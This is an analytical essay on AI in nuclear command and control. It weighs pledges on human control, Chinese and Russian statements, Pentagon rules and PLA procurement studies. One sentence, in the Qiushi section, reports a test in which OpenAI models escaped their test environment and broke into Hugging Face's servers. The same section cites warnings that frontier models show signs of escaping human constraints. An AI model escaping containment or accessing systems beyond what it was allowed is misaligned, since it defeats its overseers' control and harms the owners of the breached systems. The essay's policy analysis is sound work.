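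The "at the very least" conclusion is the sound one. Mattis was talking about war in general, and Hyten's "can" describes a possibility. Rautenbach also cites an $850 million budget proposal for the American AI Initiative, but that was for AI research broadly and is not evidence about nuclear command. Later evidence did support him: Cotton confirmed the exploration in 2024, and in 2025 the command stated that it needed data scientists with AI expertise. When several commanders repeat the same position over more than five years, it is more likely to reflect the institution's plans than one officer's enthusiasm.

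Admiral Richard Correll succeeded Cotton in December 2025 and isn't bound by Cotton's promise about human decisions. Correll's own prepared testimony would show whether he repeats that promise along with the praise for AI. If he praised AI but left out the human decision, that would be worth investigating, though a shorter speech could also explain the omission.

### An American "dead hand"

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin published "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" in *War on the Rocks*, an online defence magazine. The title refers to the nickname of Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system. Lowther and McGiffin argued that hypersonic weapons, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones were leaving a president too little time to respond to an attack. They suggested, in a passage quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, that the United States might have to build "an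 automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence", and granted that many readers would find the idea unthinkable.

The article was an argument by two people who had no authority to start an American dead hand programme, published in a magazine that runs many arguments. A foreign reader could mistake it for Air Force policy because McGiffin taught at the Air Force Institute of Technology and Lowther worked at a research institute that served the Air Force. Schwartz and Horowitz correctly cite it as evidence that some scholars have advocated an American dead hand.

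Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, soon disagreed, saying in September 2019 that nuclear command and control was the one area where he hesitated about adopting AI. Lowther and McGiffin renewed their proposal in the same magazine in 2024, under the title "America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever". That suggests the government had not adopted it, since they would have had little reason to argue for it again if they believed the system was being built.

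Lin's statement that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer make the launch decision is hard to reconcile with this article, unless "seriously" means "with official backing". The proposal was detailed and apparently sincere, but it was not a programme because it had no owner, funding or requirement.

### Medvedev, Trump and two submarines

In July 2025 Donald Trump shortened his deadline for Russia to end its war in Ukraine. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council and a former president, replied on social media that each new ultimatum was a step towards war. Trump called him a failed former president and told him to watch his words. On 31 July Medvedev wrote on Telegram that Trump should remember his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be.

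In the original Russian, Medvedev called the Dead Hand *nesushchestvuyushchaya v prirode*, "non-existent in nature". Some English versions had "fabled" or "legendary", which loses the sarcasm. He was threatening Trump with a system while pretending that it doesn't exist. Readers had to know about the system to get the joke, and they did, because Perimeter had been public knowledge for decades. The post didn't reveal anything new about the system's condition or anything about AI.

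Medvedev also had no authority to launch anything. He had made many nuclear threats since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and had faced no visible consequences when Russia didn't carry them out. His threats are therefore very weak evidence of what Russia would do.

The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two "Nuclear Submarines" to move to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were "more than just that". He didn't say whether the submarines carried nuclear weapons or only ran on nuclear power. For outsiders, the announcement was also close to cheap talk, though Russian commanders may have known more. Moving a submarine looks like a sunk cost, because it uses fuel and takes the vessel away from other work, but outsiders couldn't tell whether any vessel had changed course. The US Navy keeps the submarines' positions secret, and some US missile submarines are always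 on patrol anyway.

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, played the matter down on 4 August. He said American submarines were on duty all the time and urged everyone to be careful with nuclear rhetoric. He spoke for Putin, who does have authority over the weapons, so his remark was better evidence of Russian policy than Medvedev's. The exchange still matters to anyone studying the risk of war, because a post with almost no information in it was followed within a day by an announced movement of forces.

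### How analysts rank Chinese sources

Chinese officials give few unscripted interviews about nuclear weapons, so analysts rely more on published texts. Paul Godwin and Alice Miller explained how to rank these texts in *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), a study for the US National Defense University. They examined the warnings Beijing issued before using force, including in Korea and in its border wars with India and Vietnam, and found that the warnings escalated in a fairly consistent order.

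Statements by China's top leaders or in the name of its government are among the most authoritative, and foreign ministry statements outrank answers by the ministry's spokespeople. In *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, an editorial carries more weight than an article by an unnamed "Commentator", which outranks pieces under lesser pen names. Signed opinions by academics and retired officers rank much lower, however fierce they are. The ranking works because higher-ranked texts need approval from more senior people, who will have to answer for them, while a retired officer writing in a popular tabloid may speak only for himself.

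Godwin and Miller built the ladder to judge whether China was about to fight, and it is less suited to finding weapons programmes. A high rank shows that the leadership accepts a statement, but the statement may still describe a hope, a fear or someone else's weapons.

### The *Qiushi* essay

*Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the theory journal of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China’s plan to beat America in the AI race* calls it the party's most authoritative journal. On 16 November 2026 it published an essay by Qing Yuan, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The byline gives no post or institution, and the name may well be a pen name.

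Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. The first claim is unqualified, but the Chinese text hedges the other two with words for "possibly". "Intelligence explosion" is an uncertain translation of *zhineng baofa*. The English term usually means AI rapidly improving itself, but some Chinese readers take the Chinese phrase more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, according to *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong.

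Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the essay doesn't call for slowing AI development. Both can be right, because Sheehan was talking about the wording and the outlet, and a party journal can print a stronger warning while policy stays the same.

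In November Qing Yuan stated the danger to human survival directly, without attributing it to a foreign expert or quoting a sceptic for balance. This was new compared with a July commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, which ranks below the printed journal. The commentary, Zhong Yan's (2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, discussed who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. It followed a test in which OpenAI models escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Zhong Yan attributed the gravest fears to foreigners, citing Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of complete loss of control and Elon Musk's warnings, and then quoted Yann LeCun as a sceptic.

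Other parts of the essay were not new. Both texts contain the same passage about building systems of law, monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control". When two authors use the same sentence months apart, it is probably approved language. Both also cite Xi Jinping's speech at a July conference in Shanghai, in which he called for AI to be safe and controllable. The sentence about human control is therefore better evidence of the party line than the sentence about human survival, which shows more about how strong a statement the journal's editors were willing to publish.

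On 27 November, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), an extract on *Qiushi*'s website, repeated the warning word for word. The extract linked to the original essay, so it counts as the same source rather than independent confirmation. The repetition does make it less likely that the warning was a careless editor's mistake.

China's minister of state security had already written an essay about AI risk in September. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reports that the minister listed six main dangers, one of them to the security of the political regime. Because he has authority over the subject, his essay is better evidence of what Chinese security officials worry about than one by an unidentified essayist. It came as Beijing was rejecting American calls to slow AI development.

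Qing Yuan says very little about military AI, warning in one sentence that states are deploying autonomous combat platforms faster, that AI command systems leave less time for decisions, and that an algorithm's mistake could quickly escalate a conflict. The sentence names no country or system, and the essay doesn't mention nuclear weapons. A government could have published that sentence whether it had renounced such systems or was building them and feared that its rivals were ahead, so the sentence is almost no evidence for or against any Chinese programme.

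Qing Yuan's essay advises countries to start cooperating where sensitivities are low, on climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and to hold long-term talks on autonomous weapons. This suggests that Qing Yuan doesn't expect Beijing to accept early inspection of its military AI. The essay appeared three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. jacquesthibs reports that the US treasury secretary said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed humans should stay involved in military decisions, and that China's short record of the meeting gave little more detail. An American account of what Xi accepted is weaker evidence of Chinese policy than a Chinese one would be.

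### When cheap talk is true

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a founding paper of the theory, that remarks can be informative even when the speaker gives up nothing to make them, provided speaker and listener want similar things. The remarks become less informative as their interests diverge. Cotton needed the engineers in Omaha to understand what his command wanted, so he had good reason to tell them. Medvedev had no comparable reason to inform Trump accurately about Perimeter. Remarks to suppliers and subordinates therefore deserve more attention than threats to enemies, although the threats get more news coverage.

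Boasts can also be true. In November 2015 Russian state television filmed a meeting between Putin and his generals and showed a page describing a nuclear-powered underwater drone that could contaminate an enemy's coast. Peskov said that the broadcaster had shown secret material by mistake. Some Western observers reasonably suspected a deliberate leak meant to scare them, since showing a drawing on television takes almost no effort. But in March 2018 Putin presented the weapon publicly, and Russia later tested it under the name Poseidon, so the programme was real even though the leak may well have been deliberate. Nikita Khrushchev's boasts about his missiles in the late 1950s had much less basis in fact.

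Reassuring remarks can be just as easy to make. In January 2022 Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said after talks with the United States that his country had no intention of attacking Ukraine. Russia had by then spent heavily to move about 100,000 troops close to the border, and the build-up was visible in commercial satellite pictures. Russia invaded six weeks after his statement.

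## What official policies and pledges commit states to

Ryabkov's assurance was one man's answer after a meeting. Written pledges about AI and nuclear weapons usually pass through several ministries, and officials argue over single words, so the exact wording can be informative. Most pledges contain some version of "human control" or "a human in the loop", but the states have never agreed what either phrase means. It is easier to begin with whether each pledge covers informing a nuclear decision, making it or carrying it out, and some apply to only one of these steps.

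Most of the wording below comes from two works. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects pledges for a speech Kimball gave as director of the Arms Control Association. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a study for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, traces how the Chinese and American positions changed.

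| Date | Text | Key wording | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions | All three |
| 2022 | Joint US, British and French paper | "Human control and involvement" for the same kinds of action | All three |
| November 2024 | US and Chinese accounts of a Biden–Xi meeting | "Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
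| December 2024 | US defence authorisation act | AI should not compromise "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | Mainly execution |
| November 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | "All relevant weapons systems are under human control" | Unclear |
| May 2026 | Russian report to a treaty conference | Human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
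| 2026 | US report to the same conference | A human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" | All three |
| November 2026 | US treasury secretary's account of a Trump–Xi meeting | No "major military operation" without "a human being involved" | The launch |

### The American pledge and the ones that followed

The 2022 pledge appears in the Nuclear Posture Review, which the Pentagon uses to set out an administration's nuclear policy. Its most demanding word is "informing". Lin thought that a fully automated chain from sensor data to recommendation would technically satisfy the existing pledges. That is true of the Biden–Xi sentence, but the chain would break the 2022 pledge if the automated steps counted as "critical", which the pledge does not define.

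In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, former White House official Chris McGuire explains how the pledge came about. In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, where he had worked, recommended limits on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. He then suggested that the government publicly rule out that use of AI. He remembers Pentagon officials responding, "Okay, that's weird. Why would anyone do that?" The sentence making the pledge was accepted partly because they had more important things to argue about.

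His story may be better evidence of American intent than the pledge itself. An office planning to automate launch decisions would have had good reason to oppose the wording or try to soften it, and nobody seems to have done so. This suggests that the pledge didn't conflict with any programme, though the story is one participant's memory, and a very secret office might have kept quiet.

McGuire also reads the pledge more narrowly than its words suggest. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases", for ending nuclear use as well as starting it. McGuire insists on a human for the first decision to use nuclear weapons, but once a nuclear war is under way, he expects AI to make many decisions, "potentially even including employment decisions, but not the initial one". If someone who proposed the pledge expects it to lapse after the first strike, foreign governments can't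 be very sure how long it would last.

Britain and France joined the United States in a similar commitment in 2022. Their joint paper refers to "sovereign decisions" rather than the president's decisions because it had to apply to three governments. Britain's defence ministry had also promised that year to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons, whatever use it made of AI in its strategic systems. That promise concerns who holds authority, and it still allows wide use of AI in the equipment.

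Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the US defence authorisation act goes further than the posture review on execution. He thinks "positive human actions" could require each commander in the chain to act, as well as the president. This might rule out a case in which a president approves "option 1A" and autonomous weapons already near the enemy's missile launchers then find and attack them with no further approval. No US nuclear weapon works like this today. But Congress also encouraged the use of AI to merge data from sensors and intelligence. The act is a statement of policy and carries no penalty, but a defence secretary can't cancel it with a memo.

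The Biden–Xi sentence is much shorter, and according to Vaddi it took the United States a couple of years to obtain. He wouldn't call it an agreement. Each government put the same sentence in its own account of the meeting, which he counts as a win by the standards of US–China arms control. The sentence doesn't cover the information a leader receives from software, or what happens after the leader gives the order.

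### China's "relevant weapon systems"

A year after that meeting, China's State Council published a white paper on arms control. Its passage on military AI called for people to take "the ultimate responsibility" and for human control of "all relevant weapons systems", but did not repeat the sentence about nuclear weapons. Saalman describes this as a return to broader wording and takes it as a sign that China's posture is ambiguous and may change.

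There are some good reasons to suspect a retreat. A white paper on arms control is an obvious place to repeat a commitment about nuclear weapons, and this one discusses China's nuclear forces at some length, including early warning, command and control, and rapid response. It is also a government text, near the top of Godwin and Miller's ranking, so a careless omission is unlikely. The word "relevant" also lets Beijing decide later which systems it meant.

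But China had used the phrase long before Biden met Xi, telling a UN conference in December 2021 that "relevant weapon systems must be under human control". Chinese officials tend to reuse approved language, as they did in the two *Qiushi* texts. On this reading, the 2024 sentence was an exception that the Americans had pressed for, and the white paper went back to the usual wording. McGuire says the Chinese are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

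The omission could also come from how the drafters organised the text, which covers military AI in general. The phrase "all relevant weapons systems" can easily include nuclear ones, and a separate nuclear clause might have made it unclear what the general rule meant for other weapons. The official English version also introduced a new term, "human primacy", so the drafters were not only copying old phrases.

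Habit seems the best explanation, partly because Xi has since called twice for human control of AI without limiting it to weapons. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), he told Trump in November 2026 that the two countries should ensure AI "always remains under human control". He had used similar language at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows.

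In September 2024 China declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action, a declaration from an international summit in Seoul that emphasised human control over nuclear use. Two months later Xi affirmed much the same principle with Biden. When China refuses to sign a text, it may be objecting to a Western-led forum or to other parts of the document rather than to the principle.

China's use of the broad phrase is only weak evidence that it is backing away from the 2024 sentence. Suppose, for illustration, that China would use the phrase 90% of the time if it were backing away, and 70% of the time, out of habit, if it still meant the sentence. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, so an analyst who had put the chance of a retreat at 20% should raise it to about 24%. A refusal to repeat the 2024 sentence when another government asked for it directly would be much stronger evidence.

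### The posture review that did not appear in 2025

Saalman is similarly worried about the United States. The Trump administration published no posture review in 2025, and it put competitiveness ahead of regulation in that year's AI Action Plan. She thinks American policy may be changing and that the lack of a review makes this harder to judge.

The missing review is weak evidence that the policy is changing. Clinton, Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden all published theirs in their second year in office, so an analyst should have expected no review in 2025 whether or not the policy was changing. The longer the review stays missing after 2025, the stronger the evidence might become.

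There is also direct evidence that the pledge survived. Kimball quotes the report the United States submitted for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which includes a promise to "retain" a human in the loop. The new version lacks the words "all actions critical to", probably because somebody shortened the sentence. Read literally, though, it is broader, since it no longer exempts actions that aren't critical. Vaddi mentions a Pentagon spokesperson who said that the policy hadn't changed and that nobody was considering giving the decision to AI.

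The United States has dropped nuclear language before without giving up its commitment to human control. In 2023, the State Department's first draft of a political declaration on military AI asked governments to keep human control over actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the current version omits that passage. Kimball rightly considers this a weakness, because the declaration no longer asks other nuclear states to make the same promise. But many of the governments the United States hoped would sign have no nuclear weapons, which could explain the cut, and the United States continued to make the promise for itself. Analysts who excuse the American omission for these reasons should judge the Chinese omission by the same standard.

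Russia's report to the 2026 conference is harder to interpret. Russia described its approach as "an immutable constant" despite technological progress, with strict oversight by its top military and political leaders. But a "decisive role" for people leaves room for machines in other roles. If Russia counts the officials who would activate Perimeter as the decisive humans, it can keep the system and still make this statement truthfully.

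### What Trump and Xi agreed

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House fact sheet doesn't define an incident (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). These measures could help in a crisis, but they don't specify which decisions people must make.

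The November meeting produced something closer to a rule, at least in the American account. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

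Bessent's statement covers more than the Biden–Xi sentence because it isn't limited to nuclear weapons. He didn't mention them, but a nuclear strike is surely a major military action. However, "involved" is weaker than "control", since a person who spends two seconds approving a computer's recommendation is involved. Taken literally, his first sentence even has the AI making the decisions, with people involved in some unspecified way. He was speaking on television, so it would be unfair to read his words as strictly as a treaty and unwise to rely on them as one.

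The other accounts add little. Xinhua reports Xi's general remark about human control, but no agreed rule on military operations. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured "minimum guardrails" but "we didn't get into the definition". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Only Washington has described a rule in 2026, whereas both governments published the same sentence in 2024.

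Trump, Xi and Putin also adopted a joint "Declaration toward Peace" in Shenzhen on the same day. In *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, Croucher (2026) summarises its contents as UN reform, refined fuel, limits on international courts and the old statement that nobody can win a nuclear war, a list that does not include AI. According to Open Magazine's *'A nuclear war cannot be won'* (2026), the declaration commits the three countries to talks on reducing nuclear risks. The United States could use those talks to ask China to repeat the 2024 sentence.

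### The Pentagon's AI strategy and Directive 3000.09

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, issued an AI Acceleration Strategy meant to make the department an "AI-first" force. He ordered seven leading projects, including one on drone swarms and another on AI agents for planning campaigns and managing battles. He also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, under contracts that allow "any lawful use" of them. A new board can waive requirements that don't come from statute.

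None of the seven projects is described as nuclear, though one, Project Grant, is about deterrence, which may or may not include nuclear deterrence. The strategy could still affect nuclear forces, because US Strategic Command also follows department-wide orders. In March 2026 its commander, Admiral Correll, told Congress that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" and linked this to the department's "AI-first" workforce initiative, in a passage Kimball quotes. Correll was describing the analysis of large amounts of data, which is decision support. His statement is good evidence that AI informs the command's work, but not that anyone wants AI to order a launch.

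Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, is the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy in weapons. It applies mostly to weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". Senior officials must review many such weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Some defensive systems under human supervision, such as those that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship, don't need this review. The deputy secretary can waive it when the military need is urgent.

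The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every strike, though it is often mistaken for doing so. Saalman notes that the American standard is "human judgement" for conventional weapons but "human control" for nuclear decisions. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to activate a weapon that then picks its own targets. The two standards conflict on aircraft and missiles that can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads, because the same software may serve both missions.

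The directive's larger gap for nuclear command is that it covers only weapon systems. A program that merges radar data and alerts a president to an attack is not a weapon, so its designers could comply fully with Directive 3000.09 and still build the automated chain that Lin fears. The posture review's word "informing" does apply to such a program. The directive is also easier to waive than the 2024 act. Because it is the Pentagon's own rule, a board that can waive non-statutory requirements could in principle waive parts of it, but the board cannot waive an act of Congress.

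### What a pledge shows about intent

A government secretly automating its launch decisions would almost certainly still promise human control, because refusing would attract attention. The promise alone is therefore almost no evidence that a government is keeping it. Kimball (2026) complains in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the human-in-the-loop principle has "no agreed definitions, rules of the road, or accountability mechanisms".

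A state that has made no pledge about AI may still have a rule that forbids a machine from launching nuclear weapons on its own. Saalman finds that Indian officials rarely discuss AI and nuclear weapons together, and that a long 2022 defence ministry report on military uses of AI doesn't contain the word "nuclear". But in 2003 India announced that a Political Council chaired by the prime minister was "the sole body which can authorize the use of nuclear weapons". An autonomous launch would break that rule, even though the rule wasn't written with AI in mind.

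Public pledges are still useful because they give people something to enforce. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of the company's models, a Pentagon spokesperson restated the nuclear pledge on the record. Officials who dislike a project can cite the pledge inside their own ministry, and members of Congress can ask a commander whether a new system complies with it.

A pledge is more useful when it is worded precisely, because analysts can then recognise a breach even if nobody can check compliance from day to day. For example, a leaked requirement for Lin's automated chain would conflict with the 2022 posture review, but not with the Biden–Xi sentence and perhaps not with the Shenzhen understanding.

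### Proposals to define human control

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly urged nuclear states to publish policies "affirming and operationalizing" human control over command systems that include AI. Kimball suggests that states keep AI used for early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and install automatic "firebreaks" that block any step towards nuclear use until a person approves it. He also says they should not use AI to select nuclear targets, either in advance or during a war, and should report regularly to a standing group of government experts. In his September editorial he also proposes independent audits.

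The physical separation would probably be the easiest to check, since an inspector can trace a cable more easily than a line of code. But inspections would mean letting foreigners near some of the most secret equipment a state owns. Regular reports are more realistic. A government could lie in them, but it would have to keep its lies consistent from year to year, and a sudden change or a missing report would give analysts a reason to investigate.

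Vaddi and Kimball disagree more fundamentally about the ban on AI in targeting. Vaddi thinks AI could tell a president which targets no longer need a strike because something else has already destroyed them, which might reduce the number of nuclear weapons used. Kimball fears that a leader with minutes to decide would choose from a computer's list of options without considering others. The same software could have both effects. McGuire calls a general rule of "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong" because he expects AI to improve early warning, but Kimball's separation rule would allow AI to be used for that purpose.

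Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents an American and a Chinese perspective on steps the two countries could take on acceptable uses of AI in national security. A joint text can show which ideas experts on both sides will endorse, but a Chinese scholar's signature doesn't commit Beijing. Washington may be just as hard to persuade. After the September summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in a post quoted by Stan that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". An international body that reviewed American nuclear software would almost certainly conflict with that position.

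## What budgets, contracts and technical papers show

A government has to be more specific when it buys software than when it makes a public pledge, because it must describe the product, agree a price and set a delivery date. Some of the resulting documents are public, and they are usually better evidence of real work than a speech because they commit money. But most of them describe one small purchase. A document showing that the Chinese navy bought a target-recognition algorithm, for example, would be weak evidence about who or what would decide to fire.

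### From a pile of notices to a finding

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publish many purchasing notices so that companies can bid. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has used these notices in three studies. The earliest, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), is the easiest to follow step by step.

The researchers started with 66,207 notices from April to November 2020 that announced a requirement, invited bids or named a winner. They concentrated on awards, which show that the buyer went ahead, and found 18,354 that were unclassified and gave details.

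They then searched the contract names for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned", "intelligent" and "learning". This left 523 contracts, which they checked by hand. The Chinese word for "learning" had matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning, and "automatic" had matched contracts for factory machinery. They discarded 180, about a third, and kept 343.

The researchers then labelled each contract by use, such as surveillance or maintenance. They checked their labels with Elicit, an AI research assistant. Its labels matched theirs in 50% of cases at first, and in 62% after they reviewed the disagreements and changed some labels. They settled the remaining disagreements using their own judgement. With agreement that low, another team might well have reached different totals for each use.

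The buyer can be hard to identify because PLA units often buy under five-digit cover numbers. CSET matched Unit 63672, for example, to the Northwest Academy of Nuclear Research. In 2020 that unit ordered an "enclosed space automatic frequency modulation device", which CSET listed among AI-related contracts for electronic warfare. The device has no apparent connection with launching weapons, so a report that a Chinese nuclear institute had bought military AI would be defensible but misleading.

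So the analyst still has to ask what function the buyer is paying for. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that debates about military AI should deal with particular systems and their uses, because "AI" covers too many different things. For nuclear forces, an analyst needs to know whether the product informs a decision, recommends one or carries one out. A contract's name seldom makes this clear. Names in CSET's collection included "intelligent control equipment" and "smart management systems".

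### False hits, missed terms and secret lines

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false hits when the thing it is looking for is rare. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study of how Chinese forces use the DeepSeek models, puts the traffic on one procurement platform at around 25,000 notices a day. Suppose that 100 of them really involve AI, and that a filter finds 90 of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It will return 90 real hits and 249 false ones. (Apart from the 25,000, these numbers are invented.)

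A short list of search terms, by contrast, can miss relevant systems. CSET's 14 terms did not include "neural network", so the search would have missed a "neural network sonar classifier" unless its name also contained one of the 14. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used hundreds of terms, but some of the words they accepted in titles were as broad as "data", "server" and "analysis". To limit false hits, they also had a language model judge every notice, and a person decided whenever the model and the keywords disagreed. An error shared by both could still get through.

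Translation can also create ambiguity. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) warn that in requests concerning satellites, the Chinese phrase for "target detection" can also mean ordinary object detection. In the same requests, "algorithm" may refer to AI or to the mathematics of orbits.

Secrecy is the most serious problem because it hides some kinds of notices more than others. In CSET's 2020 collection, the PLA had marked about a quarter of all notices confidential or secret. The share was 13% for awards made after bidding and 52% for notices setting out requirements. Outsiders therefore find out who won a contract more often than what the military wanted, although a written requirement is better evidence of intent. The most sensitive projects may never produce a notice.

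### Three studies of what the PLA buys

| | CSET (2021) | McFaul and colleagues (2025) | Probasco and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April–November 2020 | January 2023–December 2024 | January 2023–December 2024 |
| Documents | 343 AI-related contract awards | 2,857 AI-related award notices | More than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals |
| Main question | What does the PLA buy? | Who supplies it? | What does the PLA want for command, sensing, cyber operations and targeting? |
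| Main results | Autonomous vehicles 35%, intelligence and surveillance 18%, maintenance and logistics 11%, command and control 4% | 1,560 winners; of the 338 with two or more contracts, nearly three-quarters were firms reporting no state ownership | Many requests for decision support, data fusion, submarine detection, surveillance and deepfakes |
| Money | Average of $240,000 where the notice gave a price | $535.5 million across 2,090 notices with prices | Mostly small budgets, often with three to six months to deliver |

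Both later studies counted data collection and any hardware that might support AI, so the figure of 9,000 is not a count of AI systems. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by military task, because many documents were too vague or covered several tasks.

The 2021 study is best known for its estimate that the PLA spends more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. CSET seems to have applied AI's share of public contracts, 1.9%, to an equipment budget of about $86 billion. But that share is based on the number of contracts, not their value, and the AI contracts with published prices totalled only $49 million over eight months. The estimate may be a floor, as CSET says, since the largest projects are probably secret, but the calculation doesn't guarantee it.

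McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 AI-related PLA awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They call this a 16% rise, but their counts give 20%. They left out the earlier months because some 2023 records were missing. The PLA was probably buying more AI, but the count would also rise if it had started publishing more of its notices.

Outsiders can check the older study more easily because CSET put the 2021 contract data online. Probasco and colleagues quote from requests that are no longer on the web, and they left out the references because the documents are sensitive. Other researchers have to contact the team to trace a quotation.

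### Command software and nuclear launch

Only 15 of the 343 contracts in the 2021 study concerned command and control. Where CSET could find enough detail, the products seemed designed to support human decisions rather than replace them. One was a "battalion and company command decision-making model" from the Chinese firm 4Paradigm. Battalions and companies are small units, far below the level at which decisions about nuclear war are made.

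CSET suspected that the most important command projects were classified, so it also looked at what companies advertised. One company, StarSee, offered a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System" that would identify foreign weapons and estimate the threat they posed. StarSee named the Chinese military as a partner or client, but CSET couldn't confirm from the records that any unit had bought this product, and the advertisement alone doesn't show that the military uses it.

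By 2023–24 the PLA was asking for much more ambitious command software. Probasco and colleagues found requests for tools to predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, and tools to help allocate resources and set military objectives. One requested system would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. The requests don't prove that the PLA received working systems. The small budgets and short deadlines suggest the projects were experiments, and the researchers don't claim to know which systems entered service.

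They also suggest that the PLA doubts its officers' judgement and wants decision support to compensate. If so, the label "decision support" is less reassuring than it sounds, because a commander who bought the software because he distrusts his officers may be reluctant to let them overrule it. That is still different from removing the officers from the decision. *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*, a Decoder article that retells a magazine essay by the same three researchers, lists "autonomous decision-making systems" among the PLA's experiments, but the researchers' own report describes tools that help people decide.

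None of the three studies describes a purchase of AI for nuclear launch. The closest examples, in the 2020 data, are four AI-related contracts awarded by the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based nuclear missiles. The contracts covered forecasts of maintenance and supply needs, robotics, a "smart communications warehouse" and a tethered drone.

That absence shows very little. The Rocket Force published only 69 equipment contracts of any kind in those eight months, while the Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber and information warfare, published 1,674. The later requests included no major weapons systems, and the PLA used them largely to reach companies that had never worked for it, so China would be unlikely to seek a builder for a nuclear launch system that way.

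The AI Frontiers commentary treated the lack of nuclear requests among the 9,000 as a sign that the PLA has little interest. Probasco and colleagues describe no such request, but they don't report searching for one. If a secret launch programme had a 5% chance of leaving a public notice, an analyst who thought the programme was 10% likely to exist should lower that estimate to about 9.5% after finding no notice.

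### SIPRI's survey of nuclear-related systems

Saalman, whose work on pledges appeared earlier, also surveyed the weapons and support systems of China, India and the United States for SIPRI's February 2026 study. She began with official documents, added technical journals, industry publications and media reports, and then grouped the systems by what AI does in them.

The United States has published the most official material on AI and nuclear forces, China is a distant second, and Indian officials are reluctant to discuss nuclear uses of AI at all. The technical, media and industry reports covered the three countries more evenly, and Saalman concludes that they are a better basis for comparison than official policy.

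She is probably right about functions, because an engineer writing about a radar has to explain what its software does, while a diplomat can discuss human control without mentioning any system. But these sources have their own slant, since manufacturers like to call their products intelligent and trade journalists often repeat their claims. Saalman is careful about this, and writes that the American reports show where AI "may have been" integrated as well as where it is being integrated.

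Her examples vary enormously in how close they come to a nuclear decision:

- In China, she lists precision guidance for the DF-26, a missile that can carry a nuclear or a conventional warhead, and software for decision-making and situational awareness in radars, early-warning platforms and bombers.
- India uses AI in producing and managing several nuclear-capable missiles, including the Agni series.
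- The American entries include maintenance and planning for the B-52H bomber, diagnostics for NC3 equipment, and the use of OpenAI models by the national laboratories.

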